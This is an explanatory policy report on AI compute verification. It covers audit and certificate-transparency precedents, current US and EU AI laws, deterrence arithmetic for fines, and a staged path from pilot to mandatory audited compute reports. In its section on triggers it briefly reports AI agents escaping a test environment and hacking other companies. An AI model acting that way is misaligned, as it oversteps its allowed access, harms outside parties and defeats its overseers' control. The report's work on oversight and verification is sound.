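Auditors brought their profession's habits with them. In 1938 investigators found that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by the drug company McKesson & Robbins was fictitious. Its auditors had approved the accounts for years without physically checking that the goods in its warehouses existed, because normal practice did not require it. The profession changed its procedures the next year. An auditor who accepts a company's list of chips without visiting the data centre would make the same mistake.

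Economists disagree about whether the mandatory disclosure rules of 1934 helped investors. Benston found no measurable benefit, but others disputed the method.

### Certificate Transparency

The second precedent is closer to compute verification because it relies on hashes and public records. A browser that connects to a bank's website checks a *certificate*, a signed statement that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these statements. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, created more than 500 false certificates. One was for Google, which did not know it existed, and somebody used it to intercept the connections of about 300,000 internet users, nearly all of them in Iran.

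Engineers at Google responded with *Certificate Transparency*. An authority sends each new certificate to a public log and receives a signed receipt. The log chains its entries together with hashes, so its operator can't quietly remove one. Website owners search the log for certificates in their name that they never asked for. The log doesn't prevent a false certificate, but the victim can now find it. Browsers made it compulsory in steps:

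| Date | Who had to log certificates |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Nobody; Google started the first log and engineers published the standard |
| 2015 | Authorities that wanted Chrome to give their most thoroughly vetted certificates special display |
| June 2016 | Symantec, for every new certificate |
| April 2018 | Every authority that wanted Chrome to accept its new certificates |
| October 2018 | Every authority that wanted Apple's devices to accept its new certificates |

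Symantec had to log its certificates earlier than other issuers because a public log had exposed its errors. In September 2015, Google found a logged certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec investigated itself and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more after searching the logs for a few minutes. Symantec then reported another 164 for real websites and 2,458 for unregistered domains. Its first report had missed about 99 percent of the improper certificates it eventually reported.

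Browser makers, rather than a legislature, imposed the duty to log certificates. Their penalty was automatic, since visitors to a site with an unlogged certificate would see a warning instead of the page. The closest equivalents for compute are chip makers and cloud companies, which could refuse to supply customers that don't report. Nvidia's requirement that overseas cloud companies use its location tool is a step of this kind. Refusing supply is a weaker threat than rejecting a certificate, which makes the certificate useless, because chips that have already left the factory keep working.

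Website owners also have their own reason to search the logs for false certificates, which could harm their customers. Nobody has the same personal interest in catching false compute reports, so somebody has to pay auditors to look for them.

### Whether AI compute has a trigger

Both mandates followed the kind of public failure that the new check would expose. In one case, investors had lost money on false accounts, and in the other, authorities had issued false certificates.

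Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists three alarming disclosures by AI companies in 2026. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, Anthropic disclosed that its models wrote more than 80 percent of its internal code, and called for a way to coordinate a global pause. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked other companies.

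These events strengthened the case for testing models and controlling what they do. None of them involved a company that lied about its compute, so they have created little pressure to audit compute. The large smuggling schemes that prosecutors have described gave lawmakers a reason to verify where chips are. That helps explain why the Chip Security Act is close to passing while no comparable bill would require audits of how companies use their chips.

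A scandal over hidden training runs could take a long time to emerge, since nobody is likely to discover the runs without verification. In the Symantec case, Google could catch the company only because voluntary logging had already begun. Voluntary compute reports might likewise produce the evidence that persuades a legislature to require them.

### What current laws require

The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that rules in the EU, the United States and China require developers to report on their own systems, and that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. Three current laws differ mainly in their outside checks and penalties.

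| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Duty | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Record training compute; test models; reduce risks; report serious incidents |
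| Standard | Mostly the company's own framework | Mostly the company's own framework | The Act and its guidelines, with a voluntary code of practice |
| Outside check | No compulsory audit | A new state office oversees developers; no compulsory audit | The Commission can demand information and test models itself or through experts |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also take a model off the market |

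Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the state can check their claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify". They think California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. SB 813, the bill to certify independent verifiers, would help with model testing. Neither state law requires a company to publish how much compute it used.

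The EU's rules formally include all four parts. The Commission can ask for the logs behind a compute figure, but it has no registry that would show whether the logs cover all of a company's chips.

#### Would the EU's fine deter anyone?

Cheating is unprofitable when the chance of detection times the cost of being caught exceeds the gain. Suppose a hidden training run is worth €1 billion to a company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion. The largest possible fine is €1.5 billion, which deters the company only if the chance of detection is above 67 percent. If the chance is 20 percent, the fine deters only violations worth less than €300 million.

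For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. That is less than the gain from the hidden run, so the fine would not deter it even if detection were certain.

The power to remove a model from the market could matter more. If European customers bring in a fifth of the larger company's revenue, losing them for six months would cost it €5 billion. With the fine, the total loss would be €6.5 billion, and even a 20 percent chance of that outweighs a gain of €1 billion. This assumes the Commission would be willing to deprive European businesses of a leading model for half a year, which a company might doubt.

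California's maximum fine for one violation is much smaller, at 0.7 percent of the $138 million of chip time that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP requires. The state's law therefore depends much more on embarrassment, whistleblowers and the prospect of stricter rules than on its fines.

### What AI employees and Amodei want verified

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In the passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

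The signatories therefore wanted the means of verification before any decision about limits, and left open what to verify. To control the pace of automated AI development, a verifier would at least need to know how much compute goes into AI research and which models are used in it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers a more specific plan, with five principles for American legislation. Stanton (2026) summarises them in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Compute is not one of the five, but several would be hard to enforce without compute records.

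| Principle | What a verifier would have to establish | How compute records would help |
|---|---|---|
| A risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally | That no run or internal use escaped assessment | A complete log would show runs that have no assessment |
| Compulsory tests, with government power to block training or release | That the company uses the model it submitted, and that blocked training stopped | Reruns can identify the model; logs and meters can show whether the chips stopped |
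| Evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee | That the company hides nothing relevant from them | Evaluators could compare the log with what staff tell them |
| A waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next one | That no research job used the new model too early | The log names the model behind each internal job |
| Limits on the pace of AI progress across the industry | That a model's safeguards have kept up with its abilities | Very little; this takes tests of the model |

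Anthropic's own 14-day wait shows that verification depends heavily on definitions. According to Parekh, the company may still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait, so an auditor would have to separate safety research from capabilities research. That distinction also causes problems in allocation reports. The embedded evaluators might be able to check it, but the public can't.

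Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate and imagines six more generations of models once AI is improving itself. Six such waits would total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the rule Amodei recommends for everyone. Amodei describes the shorter wait as an experiment and says it may get longer.

Amodei does not offer such steps as a substitute for law. Stanton reports the warning that a single company's defection could endanger the public even if most others operated safely. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had concluded that transparency laws were no longer sufficient, and opposed overriding state rules with any federal law weaker than its own proposals.

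A federal mandate may still be some way off. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. Until that is settled, a compute duty is most likely to start in state laws or under the EU's powers.

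### Between rival states

No court can impose a mandate on the United States or China. The two governments could still agree on a duty, a standard and an outside check, but the penalty for a violation would be the other side's response, such as leaving the agreement and resuming the race.

Nuclear inspections show how states can accept stricter checks in stages. For two decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly verified the nuclear material that states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme that could have led to a bomb, partly at a site where they had regularly inspected declared reactors. Compute verification could similarly miss hidden compute if it covers only what is declared.

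The IAEA tested new methods with volunteer states. In 1995 its governing board approved the measures that existing agreements allowed. Those that needed new legal authority went into the *Additional Protocol*, which the board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it declares far more of its nuclear activity, including the manufacture of certain equipment, and lets inspectors visit other places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. Inspectors can also collect dust and test it for traces of undeclared work.

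Joining the IAEA's Additional Protocol is voluntary, but its duties are binding once it is in force for a state. More than 140 states have brought it into force. Iran began applying it provisionally in 2016, without ratifying it, and stopped in 2021. A state that takes part only voluntarily can withdraw just when inspectors most want to look. Reaching agreement on the protocol was also slow, taking six years even though the IAEA already existed and had a clear trigger.

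The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, but verifying others would require major investment. Checking compliance with rules for AI in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. Chinese and Western researchers published it with the nonprofit Safe AI Forum in November. The paper also discusses research on verification tools that both countries could trust, and treats oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary ways to verify a claim. An agreement could therefore begin with inspectors and add cryptographic proofs or network taps as these mature.

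Put together, these sources suggest a path with four stages:

1. *Joint demonstrations.* Engineers from both countries test the same equipment on a few racks that hold no secrets, and each team tries to defeat it. The governments move on when neither team can get a false declaration through or extract the other's data.
2. *National practice.* Each government uses the checks on its own companies. The AI Futures Project, whose own scenario put international coordination first, accepts that domestic regulation may be the better start. This stage is complete when each country has a body with the skill and authority to speak for it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that China still lacks a clearly empowered body to evaluate the risks of frontier AI.
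3. *Narrow claims in both directions.* Each side opens one declared data centre and lets the other verify a single statement, such as that certain chips did only inference. Amodo also favours narrow claims, backed by intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. The test is whether the two sides can resolve a mismatch by the procedure they agreed beforehand.
4. *A binding agreement.* Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one in which a coalition led by the United States and China restricts the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. Before signing, each government needs enough confidence that it would discover a hidden data centre in time to respond.

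Asia Society expects a process lasting at least one to two years to produce layered arrangements rather than a single arms-control treaty. Such arrangements fit the first three stages better than the last. There is some interest on the Chinese side. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that developers should not be the only ones who hold records of what their models did.

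### An audited compute report, from pilot to legal duty

Of all the mechanisms so far, the audited report of how a company divides its compute is the easiest to take all the way from voluntary to mandatory, because it needs no new hardware. A legislature could pass the law at the outset, fix the date when companies must start reporting, and use the pilot to work out the details. Companies would then gain nothing by prolonging the pilot. The EU did something similar with its AI Act, which took effect in August 2024 but didn't allow the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models until two years later.

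The numbers in the following sequence are illustrations that a regulator would have to adjust.

1. *Pilot with planted errors.* One company logs its jobs for three months. An independent team makes altered copies of the log, for instance by relabelling research as customer work, and auditors estimate the true research share without knowing what changed. **Test:** the estimate is within 6 percentage points in 59 altered logs out of 59. That would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the auditors miss this target less than 5 percent of the time, provided the planted errors resemble real cheating.

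2. *A common standard.* At least two companies use the same conversion ratios and categories, and two teams of auditors examine each report separately. **Test:** the teams' figures differ by no more than 2 percentage points. If the gap is wider, the definitions are still too vague for a fair penalty.

3. *Public reports.* Several companies publish their reports voluntarily, with total H100-equivalent hours and a margin of error. **Test:** the totals agree to within 5 percent with records of chips bought and capacity rented. In addition, at least 80 percent of a sample of legislators and journalists can say correctly, after reading a report, that it doesn't rule out hidden chips.

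4. *A legal duty to report.* The law now covers every company that controls at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months. The regulator assigns the auditors and pays them from a common fund. Companies may correct honest mistakes, but face penalties for deliberate falsehoods and for failing to file. **Test:** over a year, every covered company files, and repeat audits of a random sample confirm the original findings.

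5. *A limit with penalties.* Only at this point does the law cap capabilities research, for example at 15 percent of compute. With an error of 6 points, the regulator can be confident of a breach only when the auditor's figure is above 21 percent. **Test:** the penalty satisfies the deterrence condition for a breach of that size. If exceeding the cap is worth $500 million to a company and auditors would catch it 80 percent of the time, the penalty has to be more than $625 million. A maximum of 3 percent of turnover, as in the EU, reaches that amount for companies with revenue above about $21 billion. A legislature that won't go beyond California's $1 million should stop at the fourth stage and keep the report as a source of information.
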